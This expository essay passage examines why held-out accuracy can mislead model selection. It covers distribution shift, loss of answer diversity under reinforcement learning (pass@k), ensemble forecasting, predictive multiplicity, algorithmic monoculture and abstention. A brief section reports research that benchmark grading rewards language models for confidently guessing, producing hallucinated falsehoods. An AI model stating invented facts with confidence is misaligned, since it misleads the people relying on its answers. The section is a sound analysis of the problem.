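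Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think both findings are artefacts of the benchmarks. A model that relies on a shortcut will do worse in use only if the shortcut stops working there. They argue that the popular benchmarks do not include shifts that break shortcuts, so relying on shortcuts does not lower a model's accuracy on them. On such a benchmark, a straight-line relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under new conditions is not evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

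Suppose Model A is more accurate than Model B only when the background matches the animal in more than 90% of the pictures. On a shifted test where 93% of the backgrounds match, A loses a little accuracy but still beats B, so the test doesn't show that A would do worse than B if the share of matching backgrounds fell below 90%.

This objection would matter less if most real shifts were as mild as those in the benchmarks. Miller and colleagues included real satellite images and wildlife photographs, so the linear trend also appears outside artificial tests. But the pneumonia networks that learned to recognise hospitals show that harmful shifts also occur in practice, and a benchmark that leaves out such shifts can only support claims about milder ones.

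*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that higher held-out accuracy carries over to new conditions, even on the standard benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse, and some of the groups they found contained more than half of the test set.

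A model can score lower than another on most of a test and still score higher overall. Suppose one model scores 70% on three-fifths of the pictures and 90% on the rest, while another scores 75% and 70%. Overall, the first scores 78% and the second 73%. If the first three-fifths of the pictures all came from one hospital, the second model would be the better choice for that hospital.

A search through thousands of examples is bound to find some group with a reversed order by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their groups are semantically coherent, meaning that the examples in each have something recognisable in common. The size of the largest groups also makes chance a less likely explanation. A stronger test would be to find a group with one set of models and check whether the reversal also appears with a different set.

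### When more data raises the error

More training data from the original source nearly always lowers a well-tuned model's held-out error, but it can raise the error in use if the relation between inputs and labels has changed. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) works out exactly when this happens for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

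Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the label equals x plus noise in the training data but κx plus noise in use. With no data, the model predicts 0, and its mean squared error in use, leaving out the noise, is κ². With unlimited data, it learns the old relation perfectly and predicts x, so its error is (1 − κ)². Learning the old relation therefore reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.04 if κ is 0.8, but raises it from 0.04 to 0.64 if κ is 0.2. The two errors are equal at κ = ½.

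With many inputs of equal variance, the new weights can also point in a different direction from the old ones. If θ is the angle between them and κ the ratio of their lengths, more data helps when

κ × cos θ > ½

and hurts when it is below ½. If the weights keep their length, more data hurts once they have turned by more than 60 degrees. If some inputs keep their old effect and the others become useless, more data helps only if the useful ones carry more than half of the original signal. The amount of noise in the labels makes no difference to this threshold.

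Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty with the lowest held-out error, so overfitting can't explain the result. The model gets steadily better at predicting labels under an old relation that no longer holds.

When inputs have unequal variances, error under new conditions can fall and then rise as training examples are added. A model learns the effects of highly variable inputs from few examples but needs many more to learn the effects of inputs that vary little. If only the latter effects differ under the new conditions, later examples raise the error because the model learns effects that no longer hold.

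Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which they trained to solve regression problems from examples in its input. When the relation had changed enough, giving the model more examples of the old relation made its predictions worse. They saw similar results on simple image collections, including handwritten digits. However, the theory measures harm against a model that always predicts 0, so for a realistic change such as moderate inflation in house prices, old data would still be far better than none.

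### Holding out whole datasets

We can get a more realistic test without waiting for a shift to happen by holding out a whole dataset instead of random examples. We train on all but one of several datasets, test on the remaining one and repeat this for each dataset in turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this design, called leave-one-dataset-out, to classifiers that sort prompts for language models into malicious and harmless ones.

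Fomin used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The table gives the AUC of the same type of classifier under three designs.

| Where the test prompts came from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random fifths of the pooled datasets, each held out in turn | 0.996 |
| The usual test sets, from datasets also used in training | 0.997 |
| Datasets not used in training | 0.912 |

An AUC of 0.997 means the classifier ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.3% of pairs. At 0.912, it does so in 8.8% of pairs, about thirty times as often. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that could recognise a prompt's dataset could often label the prompt correctly from that alone. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Recognising single-kind datasets cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a gap also appeared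 among the datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Across six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. Because the gap varies this much, an average over unseen datasets is only a rough guide to accuracy on the next one. The number of datasets matters more here than the number of prompts, because 105,000 prompts from 18 sources provide only about 18 examples of what a new source might be like.

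Testing on a left-out dataset also relies on an assumption, that future sources will differ from the present ones about as much as the present ones differ from each other. This may be wrong, but it is more plausible than assuming that new sources will not differ at all, as a random split requires.

### Averages and small gains

Sometimes a shift changes only how often each kind of question comes up. Suppose a biology test is 80% microbiology and 20% botany. One model scores 90% on microbiology and 50% on botany, while another scores 80% on both. The first model has the higher overall score, 82% to 80%. If half the questions after deployment are about botany, the first model's overall score drops to 70% and the second's stays at 80%, even though each model's accuracy on each subject is unchanged.

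In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) looked for this kind of unevenness in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 language models. They grouped the questions by how similarly a model responded to them and computed a score called harmony. A group counts for more if it is larger or if the model's accuracy on it is closer to the overall average. Harmony reaches its maximum of 1 when all groups count equally. For four groups of equal size with accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 40%, it is about 0.79.

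Removing questions from overrepresented groups hardly changed accuracy on benchmarks with high harmony, such as BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. On PubMedQA, which tests medical knowledge, accuracy often shifted significantly.

However, harmony can miss obvious unevenness. If a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other, both halves are 20 points from the average, so they count equally and harmony is a perfect 1. Publishing the accuracy for each group would be more informative, especially for people who know which kinds of question they will face.

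In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued more broadly that simple classifiers usually achieve most of the accuracy available on a problem and that more sophisticated ones add only a little. Changes in the population after the data were collected, wrong labels and poorly chosen measures of error can easily outweigh these gains. Someone who adopts a complicated model for an extra half a percentage point of accuracy may therefore see no improvement in practice.

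The straight lines are a partial answer to Hand. If a change in the population lowers the accuracy of two models by six points each, the better model keeps its lead, however small. Whether the lead holds depends on how much more the change affects one model than the other, which appears on the plot as scatter around the line.

Even an R² of 0.997 allows enough scatter to hide small gains. R² is high partly because the models in the plot range from very bad to very good. If their probits had a standard deviation of 0.7, models would typically fall about 0.04 from the line, which is nearly one percentage point for a model with 85% accuracy. Some of this scatter is sampling error, since CIFAR-10.2 has only 2,000 test images. The line is therefore good evidence that a model with 95% held-out accuracy will beat one with 90% on a similar shift, but weak evidence about which of two models half a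 point apart will do better. On Camelyon17, models with the same held-out accuracy differed by up to 45 points, so Hand's argument applies to large gains there as well.

### When to expect each pattern

Teney and colleagues distinguish five patterns that can appear when researchers plot shifted accuracy against held-out accuracy.

| Pattern | When to expect it | Choosing by held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
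| Both rise together | The features that models use still predict the label | Picks a good model |
| Equal held-out accuracy, very different shifted accuracy | Several features fit the training data equally well, but only some still work | Cannot separate the best models |
| No clear trend | The same, but training is difficult and produces models of uneven quality | Helps little |
| One rises as the other falls | A feature that helped in training is now misleading | Picks the wrong model |
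| Shifted accuracy is low for every model | Almost nothing the models learned still applies | Makes little difference |

They arrange the patterns roughly by the size of the shift, with the mildest first. But a shift that looks large can be mild if the features that the models rely on keep their relation to the label. Artificial fog changes almost every pixel of a picture, yet the CIFAR-10 models' accuracies with and without fog still lay on a line. The tissue images differed mainly in how hospitals stained and photographed them, but the models' accuracies no longer followed a line.

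It is hard to tell in advance which pattern will appear. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without labels, for example from how confident the model is or how often different models agree. The tests covered 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

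We also can't assume that results on one shifted test will predict results on another. Two tests may rank models similarly just because models that do well on held-out data do well on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore proposes removing the part of each score that held-out performance predicts and checking whether the remainders are correlated. If they are, a model that does better than expected on one shift will tend to do so on the other. Without a correlation, the first test doesn't help predict results on the second beyond what the held-out score already predicts.

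A small labelled sample from the new conditions is more reliable than any of these predictions, and comparing two models takes fewer labels than measuring either one's accuracy precisely. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of the new examples, and one is four points more accurate. With 400 labelled examples, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the better model will score higher about 99% of the time.

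## What is lost when models are tuned to one score

Choosing the model with the best held-out score can be a mistake even if conditions never change. A score reduces everything a model does to one number, and tuning models to that number can remove variety people would have wanted to keep. A single model may offer fewer possible forecasts or ways of solving a problem, or the different models people use may become more alike.

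### Rain in one of two towns

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. A forecast of 10 mm for A and none for B is right half the time. Otherwise it is off by 10 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 200, so its expected squared error is 100. A forecast of 5 mm for each town is always off by 5 mm in both, for a total of 50. The second forecast scores better on squared error, although it describes an outcome that never happens. If 8 mm of rain is enough to flood either town, one of them will flood, but this forecast gives neither a reason to prepare.

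The average of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error. On a weather map, averaging over the places where a storm might go produces a wide patch of light rain. GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was more accurate than the leading conventional single forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. But they acknowledged that training it on squared error encouraged blurred forecasts when the weather was uncertain.

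Weather services have long dealt with uncertainty by issuing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. A common way to score an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts. For one place,

CRPS = average of |member − outcome| − ½ × average of |member − other member|,

where the second average is over pairs of members drawn at random. The subtraction gives credit for spread, but too much spread increases the first term by more than it saves.

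| Forecast | Expected squared error, both towns | Expected CRPS, both towns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm for A, none for B | 100 | 10 |
| 5 mm for each | 50 | 10 |
| Ensemble: half the members put the storm over A, half over B | 50 (for the members' average) | 5 |

Averaging the ensemble's members gives the blurred forecast of 5 mm for each town, so the ensemble contains everything in that forecast. By the ensemble identity, the average's error is 50, which is the members' error of 100 minus their spread of 50. Nobody could recover the two possible storms from the average alone.

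GenCast, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues described in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), produces such ensembles. It starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a weather map for 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast. GenCast beat the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast is also trained with squared error, but to remove noise, so squared error does not in itself make forecasts blurry.

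The European Centre later trained a machine-learned ensemble on a version of CRPS and put it into regular use in July 2025. But scoring each place separately doesn't measure whether a forecast gets the combination of places right. If it will rain in exactly one of two towns, each equally likely, an ensemble generated by a separate coin toss for each town would have the same CRPS as the correct one, yet half its members would show rain in both towns or neither. DeepMind's next system, described by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, was trained only on scores for separate places but still learned realistic patterns across the map. Its design helps because the same few random numbers vary the whole map at once.

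### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli (2018), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism is general. They studied image restoration, such as sharpening a blurred photograph. Distortion is the expected difference between the restored image and the original, and realism depends on how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of real ones. For each permitted level of distortion D, consider

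P(D) = the smallest possible distance between the two distributions, given that distortion is at most D.

Blau and Michaeli defined P(D) as the smallest possible difference between the distributions of restored and real images when the average error is at most D. They proved that P(D) never rises as D rises, and that it is convex under mild conditions. If the most accurate restoration is not fully realistic, a method on this curve can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. Accuracy and realism do not conflict if the input determines the answer, as when a photograph is damaged so slightly that only one original fits.

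They also showed that full realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. The storm example reaches that limit, because a forecaster who draws one of the two possible storms at random has an expected squared error of 100, against 50 for the blurred forecast. A compromise, such as predicting 7.5 mm for one randomly chosen town and 2.5 mm for the other, has an expected squared error of 62.5.

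A realistic output can still be wrong. The random forecast puts a sharply defined storm over the wrong town half the time, and a sharpened medical scan might show a convincing detail that isn't in the patient's body. People who see only one output may be better off with the blurred one, because it doesn't show a distinct storm where there is none.

### One attempt or many

Language models can produce many different answers to the same question, and training can narrow that range. Developers often improve a model's mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several attempts at each problem, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

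The usual score for the result is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose one model solves each of ten problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@10 is about 0.999. Another model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so it scores 0.6 on both measures. Someone choosing by pass@1 would pick the second model, although the first can solve every problem within a few tries.

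In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

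Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The trained models' answers were less random, but this did not fully explain the result. When the researchers raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts at each problem (large k).

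### Lucky answers and cut-off answers

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. The result depends on another language model's judgments of the reasoning, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that model's reliability with manual checks.

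Luck probably doesn't explain all of the original finding. Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest school-level problems the models solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, pointed out that limits on answer length could by themselves create or hide a reversal, because evaluators count unfinished answers as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. The curves are also noisy, so Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models at the usual token limits,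 only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Reversal supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
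| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Failing to detect a loss in these tests is weak evidence that nothing was lost. In one of Yang's earlier comparisons, 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size. Yang therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in four ways with GRPO and tested the results on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. By 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, although only one of the four reversals met Yang's standard. A version trained on written solutions solved 24 more than the base model.

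The losses in some small models are therefore real but slight. One of the GRPO models gained 23 points in pass@1 and lost about half a point at 4,096 attempts. Someone who can make only a few attempts would clearly prefer it to the base model.

### How correct solutions disappear

Results on individual problems also changed much more than the total did. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Of the 1,060 problems, ProRL and DeepScaleR each failed 33 that the base model had solved and solved only about a dozen that it had not. On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models usually finished their answers, and more than half the time they reached the same wrong one.

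*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a simplified account of how training could cause such losses. In this account, training changes how often a language model uses each of several solution methods, and these frequencies are the same for every problem. Suppose one method solves six of the ten problems in the earlier example and another solves the remaining four. A model that uses each method half the time solves every problem half the time. Training makes it use the first method more often, because that method solves more problems.

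| Use of the method that solves six | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Liu proves that if every method is the only way to solve some problem, any shift that raises pass@1 must make some problem less likely to be solved. The theorem does not apply to a model that learns which problems need which method, and such a model could solve all ten problems on the first try. Liu's claim that reinforcement learning can't expand what a model can solve therefore depends on an assumption that real models may not satisfy.

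Training can also discard one of several correct methods for the same problem. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that the reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers. If algebra and geometry both always give the right answer, a model that uses only algebra gets the same reward as one that uses each half the time. But training samples the more common method more often, and so reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. A method with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Once a method becomes much rarer than that, training almost never samples it and can't bring it back.

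A similar process could explain the lost problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that losses will concentrate on problems whose correct solutions are rare, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a right one. If every attempt in a group fails, the reward gives GRPO no information about which was closest to correct.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving the model a few worked solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on solutions to them and then continued with GRPO. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary GRPO. Training that includes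 reinforcement learning can therefore expand the set of problems a model solves, but the new methods came at least partly from the stronger model.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself mostly changes which existing abilities a model uses. For arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the distribution of a model's outputs without reshaping the internal representations associated with reasoning errors. But the pass@k experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit for much larger models.

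### Less variety with the same pass@k

Pass@k can't detect every loss of variety. It depends only on how often attempts at each problem are correct, so if a model that always uses algebra and one that also uses geometry are right equally often on each problem, they have the same pass@k at every k.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level mathematics, some with GRPO and others to imitate the model's own shortest correct answers.

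| | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Variety of wording among correct answers | 0.436 | 0.512 |

The last row gives the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. It was 15% lower with GRPO, and still 14% lower when Rath and colleagues cut all the answers to the same length. Pass@8 and pass@32 did not clearly differ between the methods, but the study might have missed a difference of two or three points.

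The 15% is a difference between two trained models, so it doesn't measure how much variety GRPO removed. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares another small model before and after GRPO. On the same kind of problem, a measure of how much the equations differed between correct answers fell from 0.59 to 0.38. It also fell on all five other mathematics benchmarks.

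Answers can differ in wording or equations without differing in ideas, and a student who wants one correct answer may not care about either kind of variety. Variety matters more if something later rules out the usual method. Suppose a model uses one of four correct methods 97% of the time and the others 1% each. If the usual method stops working, only 3% of its attempts will succeed until someone retrains it. If it had used all four equally, 75% would still succeed. Lochab and colleagues prove that equal use gives the best guarantee when nobody knows which methods will fail. Someone who knows that one method is especially likely to fail could do better by using it less.

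### Training on a different score

One objection is that if squared error causes blurred forecasts and pass@1 causes narrow answers, developers should choose a better score rather than accept error. The success of ensemble weather forecasts supports this view. So does the example with two methods, where a model trained to maximise pass@10 would keep both, using them 51% and 49% of the time.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduces a way to train language models directly on pass@k. The method rewards attempts according to how well sets of k attempts do together, so a wrong attempt gets some credit when others in its group succeed. If one of eight attempts is correct and k = 4, the correct attempt receives 0.50 and each wrong one 0.21. If four are correct, the wrong ones receive 0.49, almost as much as the correct ones. The training therefore does little to make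 the model more reliable on problems it can already solve and concentrates on those it rarely solves.

Training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised its pass@16 on a mathematics benchmark from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, during training can improve both scores.

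Lochab and colleagues compared pass@k training with GRPO and with their own method, which penalizes a model for using its correct solutions unequally. The percentages are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and measure | GRPO | Pass@k training | Penalty for unequal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill 1.5B, pass@1 | 41.8% | 35.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-Distill 1.5B, pass@64 | 74.8% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
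| DeepSeek-Distill 7B, pass@1 | 47.4% | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B, pass@64 | 79.7% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | 34.1% | 28.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pass@64 | 68.4% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Variety of equations among correct answers | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.215 |

Pass@k training raised pass@64 for all three models, though hardly at all for one, and lowered pass@1 by about five to seven points. It barely changed the variety among correct answers, which pass@k doesn't measure. The penalty did increase that variety, and for two of the three models it raised pass@64 with almost no loss in pass@1. A bonus for randomness in general lowered variety among correct answers to 0.154, so it was no substitute for rewarding the specific kind of variety wanted.

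The objection is therefore mostly right. Developers can keep a kind of variety if they can measure it and optimise for it. But the optimisation also matters, because training with GRPO tends to settle on one correct method even though the reward doesn't favour any of them. A better score also helps only with the losses someone has thought to measure.

### Many equally good models

A single score can also hide differences among models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Breiman defended test accuracy as the criterion for a good model, but also observed that many quite different models can meet it equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, a linear model can use any of about 140,000 sets of five variables chosen from 30, and many of the resulting models may fit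 within 1% of the best one. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Equally accurate models can behave differently under new conditions, as described in the discussion of underspecification. They can also disagree under the original conditions, which matters if they make decisions about people. Two lending models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants could disagree about as many as 20%, if they are wrong about different people. Those applicants would get or be refused a loan depending on which model the bank happened to choose.

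Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much predictions differ between models with similar error, using data on whether people who had been arrested were arrested again. They searched for linear models whose error was within one percentage point of the best model's. One of these models disagreed with the best model's predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the models was used.

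Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that developers can choose among equally accurate models by another criterion, such as how equally they treat different groups of people. A bank could do this without accepting more errors. It could also run several good models and have a person review the applications on which they disagree. Someone who trains one model and checks only its accuracy would not find out that the other models existed.

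### When everyone uses the same model

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by a single employer is not necessarily a moral wrong. An applicant whom one firm rejects for a poor reason can apply to another. But if all firms use the same model, the same reason can exclude that person from a whole field of work.

Suppose each of three employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three, but if they use the same model, that figure rises to 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring those rates separately would not reveal the difference.

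Independent mistakes also have a drawback. If three employers each wrongly accept 20% of unqualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, an unqualified person who applies to all three has a 49% chance of at least one offer, compared with 20% if the employers share a model. This may not matter much for an office job, but it would for a pilot's licence.

Sharing a model can also harm the firms that use it. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two competing firms can be worse off when both adopt a more accurate algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 10, 6 and 2 to either firm, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. An evaluator either ranks the candidates correctly or puts the best one last. Each firm's own staff make this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff.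 An algorithm makes it 6% of the time, but if both firms use it, they make the mistake together. The table gives the expected value of the candidate a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own staff | 7.84 | 7.67 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 8.23 | 7.76 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 7.76, less than the 7.84 each would get if both relied on their staff. Both firms overlook the best candidate 6% of the time with the shared algorithm but only 4% of the time with separate staff, because the second firm's staff usually notice a candidate the first firm's staff missed.

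A better score might not solve this problem. Someone could measure how often every firm overlooks the same good candidate, but no single firm has a reason to give up the more accurate algorithm. Keeping the evaluators different might require cooperation or regulation.

### How similar real models' errors are

Models from different suppliers can make correlated mistakes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for text, images and speech. They found that all the systems failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to individual systems rarely reduced these shared failures.

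Even systems with nothing in common would make some errors on the same inputs, because certain inputs are hard for all of them. Choosing the same wrong answer is a stronger sign of similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong options would have produced agreement about a third of the time. Part of the difference could arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others.

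Larger and more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies or had different designs. This makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes. If two models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong in 2.5%, ten times as many. More accurate models may still fail together less often overall, because they make fewer mistakes.

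### What this leaves of the case for tolerating error

Most of the examples support accepting a worse result on a particular score, which is a narrower claim than saying that errors are useful. A member of the weather ensemble has a larger expected squared error than the blurred forecast, but the ensemble as a whole does no worse by that measure. The model that solves every problem half the time is better than the one that always solves six of the ten only if someone can use its extra attempts. With ten attempts at each problem and a reliable way to check answers, it solves almost all ten. With one unchecked answer to each, it solves five on average, while the other model solves six.

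The hiring example comes closer to a case for tolerating error, since two less accurate evaluators together overlook fewer good candidates than one shared algorithm. Even there, the mistakes do not help. If the firms used two different algorithms that each independently overlooked the best candidate 6% of the time, both would overlook that candidate only 0.36% of the time. Accepting the staff's higher error rate makes sense only while such independent algorithms are unavailable.

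## Which errors can be tolerated, and who bears them

An error rate counts every mistake equally, whether it wastes a minute or costs a life. Someone choosing between two models should compare the expected cost of their errors instead:

expected cost = the sum, over all kinds of error, of (probability of the error × its cost).

The burden of errors includes the resources people spend finding and repairing them, as well as the damage from those they miss. By this measure, a model that is wrong more often can be the better choice if someone can catch its errors and they are easy to repair and do little damage.

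### Three per cent against one per cent

Suppose a company is comparing two models for reading the amounts on 10,000 invoices. The first misreads 3% of them, but its errors are garbled amounts that don't match the original orders, so the accounting software stops them and a clerk corrects each one at a cost of £2. The second misreads only 1%, but its errors are plausible amounts that nobody questions, and each one costs the company £200. The table gives the total cost of errors for this case, then with one assumption changed at a time.

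| | 3% model | 1% model |
|---|---|---|
| As described | £600 | £20,000 |
| An unnoticed error costs only £5 | £600 | £500 |
| The software catches 90% of the 3% model's errors | £6,540 | £20,000 |
| The software catches 60% of the 3% model's errors | £24,360 | £20,000 |

The 1% model has the lower held-out error in every row, but the 3% model costs less in the first and third. It makes three times as many errors, so the software has to catch about two-thirds of them to leave as few unnoticed as the 1% model does. If unnoticed errors are nearly harmless, catching them isn't worth the clerk's time, and the 1% model costs less.

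The company could easily get these inputs wrong. It can measure an error rate on held-out invoices, but it can learn how many errors go unnoticed only by auditing invoices that looked fine.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can also reduce the cost of its errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the 1% model passes its 500 least certain readings to the clerk, at £2 each, and these include 80 of its 100 mistakes. The clerk costs £1,000 and the 20 remaining mistakes cost £4,000, for a total of £5,000. The 3% model costs £6,540 when the software catches 90% of its errors, so the 1% model is now the cheaper of the two.

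The best time to abstain depends on the cost of being wrong. Say a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. With no penalty, the model should always guess.

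In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong guess scored no worse than admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still have ranked "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contained invented facts. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that such grading is one reason language models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

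OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which abstaining changes the ranking of two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one. If the penalty equals the credit, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, which is higher than both.

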